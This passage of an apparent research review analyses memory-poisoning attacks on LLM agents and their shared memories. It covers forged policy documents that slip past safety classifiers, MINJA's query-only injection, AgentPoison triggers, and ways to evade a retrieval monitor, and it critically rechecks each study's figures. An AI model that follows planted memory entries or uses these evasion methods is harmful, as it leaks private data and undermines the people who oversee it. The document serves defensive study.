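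Confident wording can't fully explain MIMPA's results, since the live attacker also stated its claim confidently. Another of Kwon's results may be more relevant. Three models had a reliable staff directory as well as the false note, and none of them wrongly granted a request. In MIMPA's live condition, an honest agent has a similar check in a teammate that reached its answer without hearing the claim. A poisoned shared memory removes that check because the teammate has read the same false record. Two honest agents may then agree only because they relied on the same bad source. If so, part of the damage comes from the memory being shared and wouldn't occur with a lone agent's memory. This remains a hypothesis about MIMPA, because Kwon's scenarios are artificial and the directory was correct by design.

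The agents may also just be copying past examples without weighing their source. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how agents follow retrieved examples of past work, so that an error in an old record carries over into a new task. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, designed an attack on a single agent that exploits this habit. They placed ten unsafe procedures, presented as proven successes, among 100 normal ones. For 12 ordinary requests, the software retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them were unsafe procedures, although these made up only 9% of the store. They write that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only which records were retrieved (retrieval, in Ahn and Chang's terms) and not what the agent then did (influence).

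The operator's instructions also affect whether an agent repeats a stored falsehood. MIMPA's agents are told that every record is a verified success that may be useful to them. The test agents in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) must answer only from the team's shared beliefs. An agent that repeats a falsehood under such instructions is partly doing what its operator asked.

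### G-Memory, a more selective store

Few designers would feed whole debates back to a team forever, so Ahn and Chang repeated their experiment on a more elaborate memory. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *G-Memory*, built it to improve teams' results, with no security aim. It has three layers:

- The interaction layer holds what each agent said during a task and which message prompted which.
- The query layer holds the past tasks, whether each succeeded or failed, and links between related ones.
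- The insight layer holds general lessons, each with a list of the tasks that support it.

When a new task arrives, the software finds the one or two most similar past tasks and adds their direct neighbours in the query layer. It then looks up the lessons that those tasks support. A language model also picks the most relevant old discussions and cuts them down to the essential exchanges. Each agent gets a selection suited to its role. After the task, the software stores the task, its discussion and any new lessons.

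In Zhang and colleagues' best result, the design raised success on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, from 58.2% to 79.1%. They also found that some simpler memories made teams perform slightly worse than they did with no memory. An operator who turns off a good shared memory for safety may therefore lose a lot of performance.

With gpt-5.4-nano, G-Memory reduced the stored attack considerably:

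| Attack success with G-Memory (%) | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim made live, nothing stored | 2.5 | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| Poisoned record, attacker absent | 9.9 | 13.9 | 18.4 |
| Poisoned record, attacker present | 22.2 | 34.2 | 39.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the live claim worked better than the poisoned record alone, so a stored falsehood isn't always more effective than a live one. On Gemma, though, the record alone worked better than the live claim on all three benchmarks with G-Memory, and the full attack still succeeded about half the time.

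Most of the reduction came at retrieval, which fell to between 51% and 58%. Ahn and Chang attribute this to selective memory management, but there is a simpler reason for at least part of it. The basic memory showed the team three old debates, while G-Memory showed it one, plus three lessons. Suppose the attacker poisons three of ten records and the software picks records at random. The chance of showing at least one poisoned record is then

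$$1-\binom{7}{3}\Big/\binom{10}{3}\approx70.8\%$$

with three records and only 30% with one. A basic memory that retrieved a single debate might have done much of what G-Memory did. Influence fell from 82.5% to 67.5% on TruthfulQA and from 80.3% to 71.4% on MedMCQA, but rose slightly on MMLU-Pro, from 38.0% to 41.9%.

In the Gemma runs, the payload appeared only in the old discussion, not in the lessons. A false lesson could be harder to deal with, because G-Memory adds each new task to the supporting list of every lesson the team used for it, even if the task failed. A lesson would gain supporting tasks, and more ways to be retrieved, just by being used. The same lists would help an engineer trace a bad lesson back to the tasks behind it, although they don't record which sentence or agent was responsible. Neither research team tested this.

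### An auditor that reads the debates afterwards

Ahn and Chang also had a separate model, gpt-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort, review the transcripts after each run. For every target, it read the three debates in which the attacker had planted the payload and the target debate, one at a time. They gave it the question, the retrieved records, all the agents' answers and the team's decision, but didn't tell it whether the attack had worked. It scored each debate from 0 to 100 for suspicious behaviour and flagged those that scored above 50. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had flagged none of the four debates.

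With the basic memory, the auditor lowered the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. It caught 14 of the 27 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on MMLU-Pro, but only 8 of 53 on MedMCQA. With G-Memory, the attack's success rates after auditing were 7.4%, 17.7% and 27.6% on the same three benchmarks. Like the agents, the auditor could spot a bad calculation but had little basis for judging a false medical claim.

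These figures are too favourable as a measure of prevention, because Ahn and Chang count an attack as a failure even when the auditor flags only the target debate, after the team has given its wrong answer. Only a flag on a planting debate could have led somebody to remove the record in time. With the basic memory, the auditor flagged at least one planting debate in 27.7% of MMLU-Pro cases, 33.7% of TruthfulQA cases and 3.0% of MedMCQA cases. The auditor could not remove records itself, so a person or program would have had to act on the flag.

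The experiment also didn't measure the auditor's false-alarm rate, because the auditor read only runs with an attacker. That rate matters when one case involves several checks. If an auditor wrongly flagged 5% of honest debates, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of four honest debates about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). An operator who discarded every flagged record would lose many good ones.

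### An answer key, a known queue and an empty memory

Ahn and Chang ran each condition only once, but the gap between live and stored claims in the basic memory is too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. TruthfulQA questions have only one wrong option, so any random error by the team counts as a success for the attacker. This may slightly inflate all the TruthfulQA rates, including those for the live claim.

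It is less clear how far the results carry over to working teams. The debates use multiple-choice exam questions, and the agents have no tools. An agent that could look up a drug or run a calculation would have a source outside the shared memory, as in Kwon's test with the directory. But a team with tools can also do more harm than choosing a wrong answer.

An attacker could plausibly know the queue in advance, since many teams process the same invoices or reports every month. The memory's small size probably matters more. It holds at most ten records, and the attacker may write in three of them. With gpt-5.4-nano, the attacker's careful choice of questions for planting the claim put at least one poisoned record among the three most similar to the target in 96% of cases, but a random choice would have done so in 70.8%. If three records in a store of 1,000 were poisoned and retrieval were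 random, the chance of at least one appearing in the top three would be less than 1%. A well-chosen record would do much better, but the experiment can't show how much.

The answer key is unrealistic because a working team seldom has one and relies on a test, a satisfied customer or another model to decide what counts as a success. This difference could help the attacker or the defender. A lenient judge would save the attacker's record even when the team's answer was wrong, while a strict one might detect an irrelevant passage and reject the record, as some checks on entry to shared memory are meant to do.

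The answer key also keeps the false claim from producing new entries in memory. When the team accepts the claim, its answer is wrong, so the basic memory discards the debate. Without a key, the system might save that debate as another success, adding an entry derived from the false one. Each run ends at the target question, so the experiment doesn't test whether the team recovers once the poisoned record is removed.

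Recovery would be harder because the payload targets only one question. In nearly every case, the team answered at least one planting question correctly while the payload was visible to it. An engineer who tested the memory on other questions might see no drop in accuracy and conclude that the memory was clean.

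## A forged policy document in a shared retrieval index

Engineers can also notice the harm from a poisoned store and then repair the wrong part of the system. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a case where this could easily happen in *The Misattribution Gap*. Somebody uploads a document that reads like company policy, a team of agents follows it, and the resulting reports look like the work of a badly trained model. If the engineers retrain the model, the document stays in the index and the retrained model reads it too.

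### One upload and three agents

The team writes reports for managers. A data agent looks up the relevant policies, an analysis agent summarises the obligations in them, and a reporting agent writes the final text. All three search the same retrieval index, and each query returns three documents. The index holds 90 genuine policy documents and one forgery. After each session, the software saves the agents' outputs in the same index.

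The attacker only needs permission to upload a document, for example through a web form or as an e-mail attachment that an agent files. They know whether the company works in finance or health care and which regulations its staff cite, but they don't know the agents' queries or the models. They want the reports to include a customer ID, account number, patient ID or medical record number. The study counts every appearance of one of these identifiers as a breach of data-protection rules.

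Ahad and colleagues tested 70 forgeries, 50 for finance and 20 for health care, in three styles:

- 25 cite a real regulation and give three reasons for including a named identifier.
- 35 use vocabulary that matches the queries of all three agents.
- 10 describe a procedure without ever naming the identifier.

The researchers generated most of the candidate documents with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, using public material such as US security standards and health-privacy rules, and wrote 30 themselves. Three annotators, who thought they were reviewing submissions to a compliance library, rated the generated documents for plausibility and for worrying content. The acceptance rule for worrying content seems to be mistaken, because the scale runs from 1 (highly concerning) to 5 (no concern) and the rule keeps documents that score 2.5 or less, which would be the suspicious ones. The annotators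 did not review the 30 documents the researchers wrote. The claim that human readers can't tell these forgeries from genuine policy therefore has little support.

The researchers measured a forgery's effect by running the team with and without it. Another model, Phi-4, judged whether each agent's output contained the identifier. If no agent produces the identifier without the forgery and two of the three do with it, the effect is 0.67. With gpt-oss-20b as the agents, 65 of the 70 forgeries had an effect, and the researchers call these entries "valid". Their average effect was 0.69, or 0.64 if the five failures count as zero. Averages for four other open models ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

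In 59 of the 65 valid cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the forged document as an authority in its written reasoning before complying. In one case, it treated the document as a requirement of US financial-reporting law and concluded that the account number had to appear. In the other six cases, the agent complied without mentioning the document, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed the document's influence. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its output, so the comparison of results with and without the document is better evidence of its effect.

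The measured harm depends heavily on the judge. Phi-4 found the identifier in 87.7% of outputs, but a plain text search found it in only 19.5%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to the many outputs that convey the identifier without using the field's name. The index holds policies, not customer records, so even a literal match appears to be a field name such as "customer_id" rather than a real customer's number. The experiment shows that one document can change what agents treat as required in a report, but it gives less evidence about actual leaks.

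### How the document loses its outside origin

Ahad and colleagues describe the attack as a "Trust Laundering Chain" with four steps: write, store, retrieve and comply. When the document arrives, the upload system can identify it as external. The origin is lost at the store step, because the index saves the text and its vector but has no field for the source. In later sessions, the forgery looks like any other policy to the agents that retrieve it. According to the study, storing documents without their source is the default in the toolkits LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI.

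The rule's source can be lost a second time when an agent restates the rule in its own report and the software saves that report as the team's work, much as the overnight summary dropped the customer from the refund rule. Even a system that recorded the source of every upload would need a way to pass that record on to entries derived from the upload.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured this second loss in a single agent that condenses what it has read into short memories. On one set of tasks, a small Qwen model rewrote outside content as the user's own history, workflow or confirmation in 99.0% of cases, but only 8.3% of cases led to an unauthorised action in the later task. An operator who checked only the agent's actions would have thought the memory fairly safe.

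Xu and colleagues also tried filtering the condensed memories for signs of their source. On a set of artificial cases, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time with or without the filter, because summarising had already removed those signs. A system therefore has to record the source before it summarises the text.

### What the safety classifiers passed

Four safety classifiers checked each forgery at five points: the upload, the retrieval for each agent's query, and the final report. ServiceNow had trained one of the classifiers, AprielGuard, specifically on memory poisoning.

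| Share of forgeries flagged (%) | At upload | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 0 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0 | 20 |
| WildGuard | 14.3 | 30 |

The study's abstract reports zero detections by four classifiers across 510 checkpoints, but this is true of only two of the classifiers. WildGuard flagged ten of the 70 documents at upload, before any agent had read them. It also flagged 21 final reports, so at most 49 forgeries can have passed every check, yet the study reports that 54 did. There is also a minor discrepancy in the number of checkpoints. The body gives 508 (340 from the main test and 168 from a longer run), but a results table puts the longer run at 170, which would explain the 510. The Supreme Lab project page gives both totals.

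Ahad and colleagues argue that the forgeries get past the classifiers because they are written like policies. To test this, they reduced five forgeries to bare commands, such as an order to include the customer ID in every export. WildGuard flagged four of the five, which supports the argument. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each flagged one and missed the other four. For these two, the difference between one flag in five bare commands and none in 65 policy-style forgeries could also be chance (p ≈ 0.07).

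All four classifiers flagged ten imitations of earlier memory attacks. The forged policies are harder to detect because the same sentence may be a legitimate rule at one company and a fraud at another, so detecting a forgery requires knowing whether the company issued it. A-MemGuard, a defence that checks memory entries, missed half of the forgeries it was given and blocked eight of ten genuine documents.

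### Twenty sessions with the document in place

For the longer run, the researchers chose the 14 most effective forgeries and four models, which gave 56 combinations. They measured the share of outputs with the identifier, the attack success rate (ASR), at the start and after 5, 10 and 20 sessions. From this they calculated how much of the team's initial safety remained after *T* sessions:

$$\text{SDR}(T)=\frac{1-\text{ASR}(T)}{1-\text{ASR}(0)}$$

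If half the outputs contain the identifier at the start and 90% do later, the share without it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the measure is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. On average, the measure fell to 19.3% after five sessions and was 18.5% after ten and 19.3% after twenty. In teams with no forgery, it rose slightly to about 114%.

The formula's baseline is the poisoned team at session 0, so the 19.3% measures only further deterioration, not the harm the document did immediately. The formula is also undefined when all of a team's agents fail at the start, which happened with 22 of the 65 valid forgeries on gpt-oss-20b. A direct comparison with clean teams is easier to interpret. After twenty sessions, the share of outputs with the identifier was about 70 percentage points higher in poisoned teams.

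The line is flat after session 5 partly because the result could not get worse in 36 of the 56 combinations, where every output already contained the identifier. The researchers also took no measurements between the start and session 5, so the full effect may have come much sooner. They claim that the attack persists indefinitely, but they ran only twenty sessions, and nobody tried to remove the document during them.

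The document itself hadn't changed, so the deterioration after the start suggests that the saved reports reinforced the forged rule. Measuring the reports' contribution would require deleting the document after session 5 and continuing the run. Without that step, the run shows how long a forgery works if left alone but provides little evidence about recovery.

### Three ways of assigning blame

Ahad and colleagues next used three automated methods to look for the cause of harm in 64 cases, all of which were caused by the poisoned memory. The methods come from *Who&When*, a study of how to find which agent caused a team's failure and at which step. One method reads the whole log at once, another narrows down the fault by binary search, and the third goes through the log step by step.

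| Method | Blamed the model | Blamed the memory | Called the memory's role ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Binary search | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

According to the abstract, attribution systems consistently identified the model as the cause, but only the binary search did so. Ahad and colleagues also count ambiguous verdicts as wrong, and assume that an organisation would respond to them by retraining the model. An engineer who received an ambiguous verdict might be just as likely to inspect the memory.

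They also compare the first method's 50% accuracy with the 53.5% that *Who&When* reports for ordinary failures, and conclude that memory attacks are harder to attribute. With 64 cases, a difference of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differ, since the one in *Who&When* was to identify an agent, while this one is to decide whether the fault lies in the model or the memory. And without control cases in which the model was at fault, nobody can tell whether the first method's correct answers came from detecting memory faults or from chance.

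An engineer who relied on the binary search would have retrained the model in all 64 cases and left the forged document in the index each time. Retraining could even hide the problem for a while, if the new model never printed identifiers, whatever its context contained. The document would still be in the index, though, and could cause the problem again the next time the model was changed.

### What the theorem assumes about the auditor

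Ahad and colleagues present the misdiagnosis as mathematically unavoidable. Their theorem compares two teams. The first has a sound model and a poisoned index, and the second has a clean index and a model trained to include the identifier exactly as often. According to the theorem, the two teams' logs have the same distribution over everything an audit of the model can observe, so no such audit can tell the teams apart.

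For an auditor who sees only the reports, this is true by construction, because the second model's training matches its failure rate to that of the first team. But the proof in the appendix defines the log more broadly. For each agent *i* and session *t*, it contains the retrieved text *R* as well as the agent's output *O*, the combined report *Ô* and the classifiers' verdicts:

$$L^t=(R_i^t,\;O_i^t,\;\hat O^t,\;\text{verdicts})$$

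The two logs then differ visibly, since one contains a document requiring account numbers where the other has harmless filler. The proof treats these texts as indistinguishable because the forgery looks like policy and both get a "safe" verdict. An auditor can still read them and check whether the compliance department ever issued the rule.

An auditor who can run the model can more simply give it the same queries with an empty index or with only official policies. A badly trained model will keep including the identifier, while a sound one will stop. Ahad and colleagues list red-teaming (deliberately probing a model for faults) among the audits that must fail, but a red team could easily run this comparison. Their theorem therefore applies only to auditors who observe the system without changing anything.

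The paper gives a p-value of 5.21 × 10⁻²² as empirical confirmation. That number is 0.465⁶⁴, the chance that a method with 53.5% accuracy would get 64 cases in a row wrong. It shows that the binary search did badly on this task, but it isn't evidence that every other audit would.

### Running the team again without one document

The study's own diagnostic test works by changing the index. Counterfactual composition testing, as Ahad and colleagues call it, has four steps:

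1. Run the team three times on the full index, and stop if fewer than two runs produce the identifier.
2. Sort the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the first entry and run the team three more times. If the identifier no longer appears in at least two runs, report that entry as the cause.
4. Otherwise put the entry back and try the next one.

The test doesn't depend on whether an entry looks suspicious. It found the forgery in 21 of 25 attack scenarios, or 21 of 24 (87.5%) excluding one in which the harm didn't recur even with the full index. A forensic tool that judges the content of documents found none of the 25.

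The test also raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate still reaches about 23%. These scenarios were also easy to pass, because the test stops at its first step, before it can accuse any entry, if the team does nothing wrong. A harder control would pair a badly trained model with a clean index, since an engineer needs the test to accuse no entry in that situation.

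Chance could easily produce a false accusation there. Suppose a faulty model includes the identifier in 70% of runs. Each time the test removes an innocent entry, the probability that at most one of the three runs shows the harm is

$$0.3^3+3\times0.7\times0.3^2\approx0.22$$

The test would then identify that entry as the cause. At a harm rate of 95%, the risk drops to 0.7%, so the method works better for consistent failures than for intermittent ones.

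The published figures come from the last of six attempts. Ahad and colleagues adjusted the method between attempts, for example by adding the three-run vote for particular models, and replaced one borderline document. They stopped when they had met all their targets. Over the six attempts, the detection rate ranged from 76% to 84% of the 25 scenarios, and two attempts had a false alarm. A fresh set of documents would give a fairer estimate.

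The number of runs is manageable for a small team. Three queries with three results each return at most nine entries, so testing those nine takes up to 27 runs after the initial three. Redundancy is a harder problem. If the forged rule also appears in a saved report, removing either entry alone may change nothing, because the agents still read the other. Entries could be removed in pairs, but nine entries make 36 pairs, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the size of the index.

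In the three remaining misses, all in health care, gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers after the forgery was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the saved outputs, and call it a property of the model. They may be right, since some clean health-care teams also produced identifiers unprompted. But an operator who tried to recover by deleting the document would still have the same faulty reports.

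### Labels that outlast a session

Labels are meant to limit what a forgery can do, whereas counterfactual removal finds it after it has done harm. The labels come from information-flow control, an established computer-security technique that attaches a label to data and carries it through every operation. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied the technique to language-model agents in a system called FIDES.

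In the simplest version, each piece of data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from several pieces takes the worst label among them:

$$T\sqcup U=U$$

A summary of nine official policies and one web page is therefore untrusted. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending an e-mail, a program checks the label and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision. The program doesn't need to determine whether the text is malicious.

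Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from doing much after reading a single web page. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results in variables, which the main model can pass on without reading. If the task requires information from a variable, a separate model with no tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. With OpenAI's o1 as the model, it also completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement.

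Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES over two sessions, and the forgery arrived in the first. They paired 22 documents with five models and compared FIDES with labels stored permanently with each entry.

| Attacks blocked, of 110 pairs | FIDES | Labels stored with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 108 | 108 |
| Second session | 9 | 107 |

FIDES kept its labels in the memory of the running session, so they disappeared when the session ended. It then stopped none of the attacks in 101 pairs, while the stored labels stopped 98. The other nine pairs produced no harm in either session, so neither system had anything to block.

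This problem comes from where the software keeps the labels and isn't inherent to information-flow control. The formal algorithm of Costa and colleagues also assigns a label to whatever a tool writes into a data store. A system that saved those labels with the data would still have them the next day. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a similar system, which saves its record of untrusted data at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next.

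The persistent version by Ahad and colleagues needs only two code changes. The upload function marks each outside document as external, and the retrieval function deletes phrases from external documents that match a pattern, roughly a word like "must" or "include" followed shortly by one like "field" or "identifier". In further trials, this version blocked all 24 attacks in finance but only 14 of 31 in health care. With gpt-oss-20b it blocked none of eight health-care attacks, even though the external label remained in place every time. Ahad and colleagues again attribute the health-care failures to the clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs. These failures are hard to reconcile with the 107 of 110, and a hospital shouldn't expect 97% protection.

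The label also doesn't carry over to text derived from the original document. When an agent reads the forgery and writes a report, the software saves the report as internal, although Costa and colleagues' rule would make it untrusted. *MemLineage* handles this by recording which earlier entries influenced each new entry and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the influence of an untrusted parent exceeds a threshold, the new entry is untrusted too. This can fail over a long chain of summaries. If influence starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each rewriting, the fifth link has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would by default treat the fifth summary as trusted.

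Passing on every label also has a drawback. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting all derived content could prevent much of an agent's useful work. If the reporting team's agents retrieved the same external document in every session, nearly all their saved reports would soon be labelled untrusted.

Xu and colleagues offer a compromise in which the agent can read outside information but can't treat it as authority for risky actions such as payments or deletions, which need a recorded confirmation from the user. When the records were intact, the system blocked every unauthorised risky action. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, it still blocked all attacks, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When attackers could forge 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. This protection would help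 the reporting team only if somebody classed releasing a report as a risky action, because the forged policy does its harm through text.

### Attackers who know the defence

The pattern that deletes instructions is easy to avoid. It catches "Every report must state the account identifier" but not "A report without account numbers is incomplete", which imposes the same requirement. It also matches parts of words, so the "id" in "provide" would cause it to damage the harmless sentence "Managers should provide evidence". Ahad and colleagues concede that an attacker can reword the instruction, and that a summary can carry the forged rule into an entry with an internal label.

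They make a stronger claim for another defence, which monitors for documents retrieved by very different queries. A forgery has to reach several agents to do its full damage, while a genuine policy usually answers only one kind of question. The monitor scores each document by the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between pairs of agents' queries that both retrieve it. The alarm threshold was 1.4848. Eighteen forgeries scored 1.485 or 1.544, and eight genuine documents scored 0.

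The higher score can't be right under the published formula. If *c*₁₂, *c*₁₃ and *c*₂₃ are the cosine similarities of three query vectors, each scaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum is

$$3+2(c_{12}+c_{13}+c_{23})\ge 0$$

The three similarities therefore add up to at least −1.5, so the average distance can't exceed 1.5. Either the formula or the scores contain an error. The contrast between forgeries and genuine documents may still be real, but eight genuine documents are too few to estimate how often the monitor would raise a false alarm.

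Ahad and colleagues also state a theorem that narrowing a document to escape the monitor can't make it more harmful and will usually weaken it. They rewrote five forgeries in five ways each. Eleven of the 25 versions fell below the threshold and lost their effect, and none stayed fully effective below it. But a partial effect may be enough for an attacker, and several forgeries in the main corpus misled one agent despite reaching only two of the three queries. Only one pair of queries counts toward such a document's score, so the score can't exceed 0.67, far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag any genuine policy that two agents need.

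The theorem also covers only one document at a time. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could upload several narrow documents, one for each agent, and keep every score low. The researchers wrote all the evasive versions themselves, using fixed recipes. Testing against an attacker who could query the monitor and revise the text after each refusal would be harder.

### A small archive

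A well-written forgery easily reaches the top three results when it competes with only 90 documents. A company archive may hold thousands, including several versions of the real policy. The attacker would then need to match the agents' queries more closely, although much of the right vocabulary is available in public regulations. A company that indexes only documents approved by its compliance department would stop this upload, but one that indexes every e-mail attachment would not.

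The twenty sessions were automatic repetitions of similar queries. They could represent twenty months of monthly reports or a single busy afternoon, so defenders can't convert five sessions into a length of time. No manager read a report and asked why it listed account numbers. The software also saved every output, which gives a false rule more chances to spread than saving only selected results would.

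All the models were fairly small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A more capable model might detect that a forged policy conflicts with the others, or it might follow written policy more faithfully and so comply with the forgery more often. In a short trial on AutoGen, four of five forgeries worked without changes, so the attack doesn't depend on a single toolkit. According to the project page, the paper is under review, and the code and documents will be released on acceptance. Until then, other researchers can't easily check the health-care failures or the monitor's impossible scores.

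## Outsiders who reach a shared memory through ordinary use

The forger in the compliance study needed permission to upload a document. Many memory systems don't require even that, because their software automatically writes new entries from whatever the agents read and do. An outsider only has to put text where an agent will read it, such as in a question, an e-mail or a web page.

### How reading leads to writing

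Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four write paths of this kind, which they call channels:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something. A web page tells it to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login, and it does.
- The operator's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant. A network guide mentions that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain address, and the agent files this as a fact.
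- The software condenses the history when the context fills up or the session ends. A claim that appears several times is more likely to survive, because the summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an attacker slipped in.

The attacker can dictate what the entry says only with an explicit instruction. Otherwise a model selects what to keep, so the attacker has to write something that seems worth keeping.

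Dash and colleagues trace the four channels to nine weaknesses: two in the models, two in the wording of their instructions and five in the surrounding software. The most basic is that a model receives instructions and outside data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

### What attackers had to control in 2024

Early work on these attacks did not address how the attacker's text gets into the memory. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) targets retrieval-augmented generation, which copies retrieved documents into a model's context. The attacker chooses questions in advance and adds five false texts for each to the database. In a test with about 2.7 million clean texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. A large database alone is therefore little protection against an attacker who knows the question and can write texts to match it.

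*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that this attack works only if the false texts retrieved outnumber those with the correct answer. If the software retrieves five texts, the attacker's five can fill every place. But if three of the retrieved texts have the correct answer, the two false ones should fail.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up past cases before they act, including a driving agent and one that handles health records. The attacker adds a few false cases to the store and picks a trigger, a short phrase that must appear in a later request for the attack to work. A program searches for a phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space. If vectors had only two numbers, for example, ordinary requests might point between north and east, while requests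 with the trigger would point west, where the only nearby entries are the false cases. Requests without the trigger still retrieve the usual records, so the agent seems to work normally.

The study's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. According to the introduction, the software retrieved the false cases 82% of the time, but the whole attack worked 63% of the time. The 63% is the better figure to compare with other attack success rates.

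This attacker needs partial write access to the store and a victim whose request contains the phrase. The attacker also uses the internals of an embedding model to find the phrase, although Chen and colleagues report that phrases found this way also work on other embedding models. They justify assuming write access by pointing out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia page. This is reasonable for a public source, but strangers can't edit a team's private record of past jobs.

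### MINJA, an attack by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't need write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is a normal user who can only ask the agent questions and read its replies. The agent serves many users from one shared memory, where each record holds a question and the agent's reasoning. When a user asks a new question, the software retrieves the most similar records as examples for the agent to follow.

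Suppose the attacker wants the agent to answer any question about patient A with patient B's data. The attack goes through three stages:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation, that A's data is now stored under B. The agent accepts this, its reasoning starts with the same claim, and the system saves the record.
2. The attacker asks again with less and less of the explanation. The agent now retrieves its own earlier records and copies their pattern, so it continues to make the switch with less prompting.
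3. The memory ends up with records in which a normal question about A leads to an answer about B. When another user asks about A, these records are among the most similar, and the agent follows them.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents, using nine pairs of swapped terms for each row of this table. Injection success means the agent produced the intended reasoning for the attacker's own question, and attack success means it did so for another user's question.

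| Agent and swap | Model | Injection success (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Health records, medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Web shopping, products | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Web shopping, products | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Exam questions, answers | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Exam questions, answers | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 |

Success rates average 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. Checking outcomes before storing records wouldn't necessarily help. The shopping agent, for example, saves only purchases that satisfy its user, who is the attacker when the records are being planted.

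The memories were very small, however. The health agent started with four ordinary records and the other two agents with none. Ordinary users then asked 30 or 50 questions, mixed with 10 or 15 from the attacker, who asked each in several versions. In the exam test, even for questions unrelated to the attack, only about 3.2 of the five records the agent retrieved were harmless, and its accuracy on those questions fell by 10 percentage points.

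Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary questions. When it rose from 25 to 100, attack success in the patient swap fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Injection success in that swap fell to 82.2% in their table, although they write that it stayed above 90% throughout. With 100 ordinary questions, the medicine swap still worked 88.9% of the time and the product swap 97.8%. They suggest that the patient swap was affected more because questions about patients are short and look alike, which makes harmless records more likely to be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones. A hundred questions is a small number for a busy service, and the experiment doesn't show what happens after ten thousand.

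MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. As evidence that such memories are common, Dong and colleagues cite several agent designs and a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". The setting is a poor example because it lets OpenAI train on conversations but doesn't put one user's memories into another user's context. A shared memory is more realistic for a support desk whose agents learn from every customer's case.

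### The argument about realistic attackers

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that both earlier attacks on agents assume the attacker has too much access. AgentPoison needs access to the memory store, and MINJA needs access to the agent. To use a personal assistant, an attacker would have to steal the owner's login. The objection is much weaker for the support desk, where every customer may talk to the agent.

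They separately object that *Zombie Agents*, an attack through malicious web pages, has to get its text into the memory hundreds of times, and that simply removing duplicates would stop it. MINJA's records contain different questions, so a filter for exact copies would miss them, though a filter for near-copies might catch some of the shortened versions.

In GhostWriter, Torres and colleagues' own test, the attacker can only send e-mails and calendar invitations to somebody's assistant. In one e-mail, the attacker claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant processes its owner's mail automatically and saves the address, then uses it when the owner asks to write to that colleague. Torres and colleagues first had each assistant build up a memory from a simulated working week, then ran 16 such scenarios five times each on five memory designs and four models.

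The assistants stored the false content in about 98% of cases. The stored text then changed what the assistant did about 60% of the time on average (the activation rate). The study describes this as activation after retrieval, so the share of all e-mails that worked may be lower. ExpeL, a design that stores past attempts as examples to learn from, had the lowest activation rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. According to the researchers, agents treat a past attempt as less authoritative than a stored fact.

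Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *MemPoison*: real memory systems don't save everything they receive. A model extracts what seems important, splits it into separate facts and rewrites them. This can drop a trigger phrase as noise, separate it from the false claim or change its wording. It can also break up MINJA's chain of reasoning.

Their own attack uses a trigger that looks like a name, because summaries tend to keep names intact, and ties it to the false claim in a single sentence. As with AgentPoison, a program adjusts the trigger so that requests containing it retrieve the false entry. The comparison used three agents (personal, medical and financial), each with 2,000 harmless entries and normally one poisoned entry. The ranges below cover the three agents:

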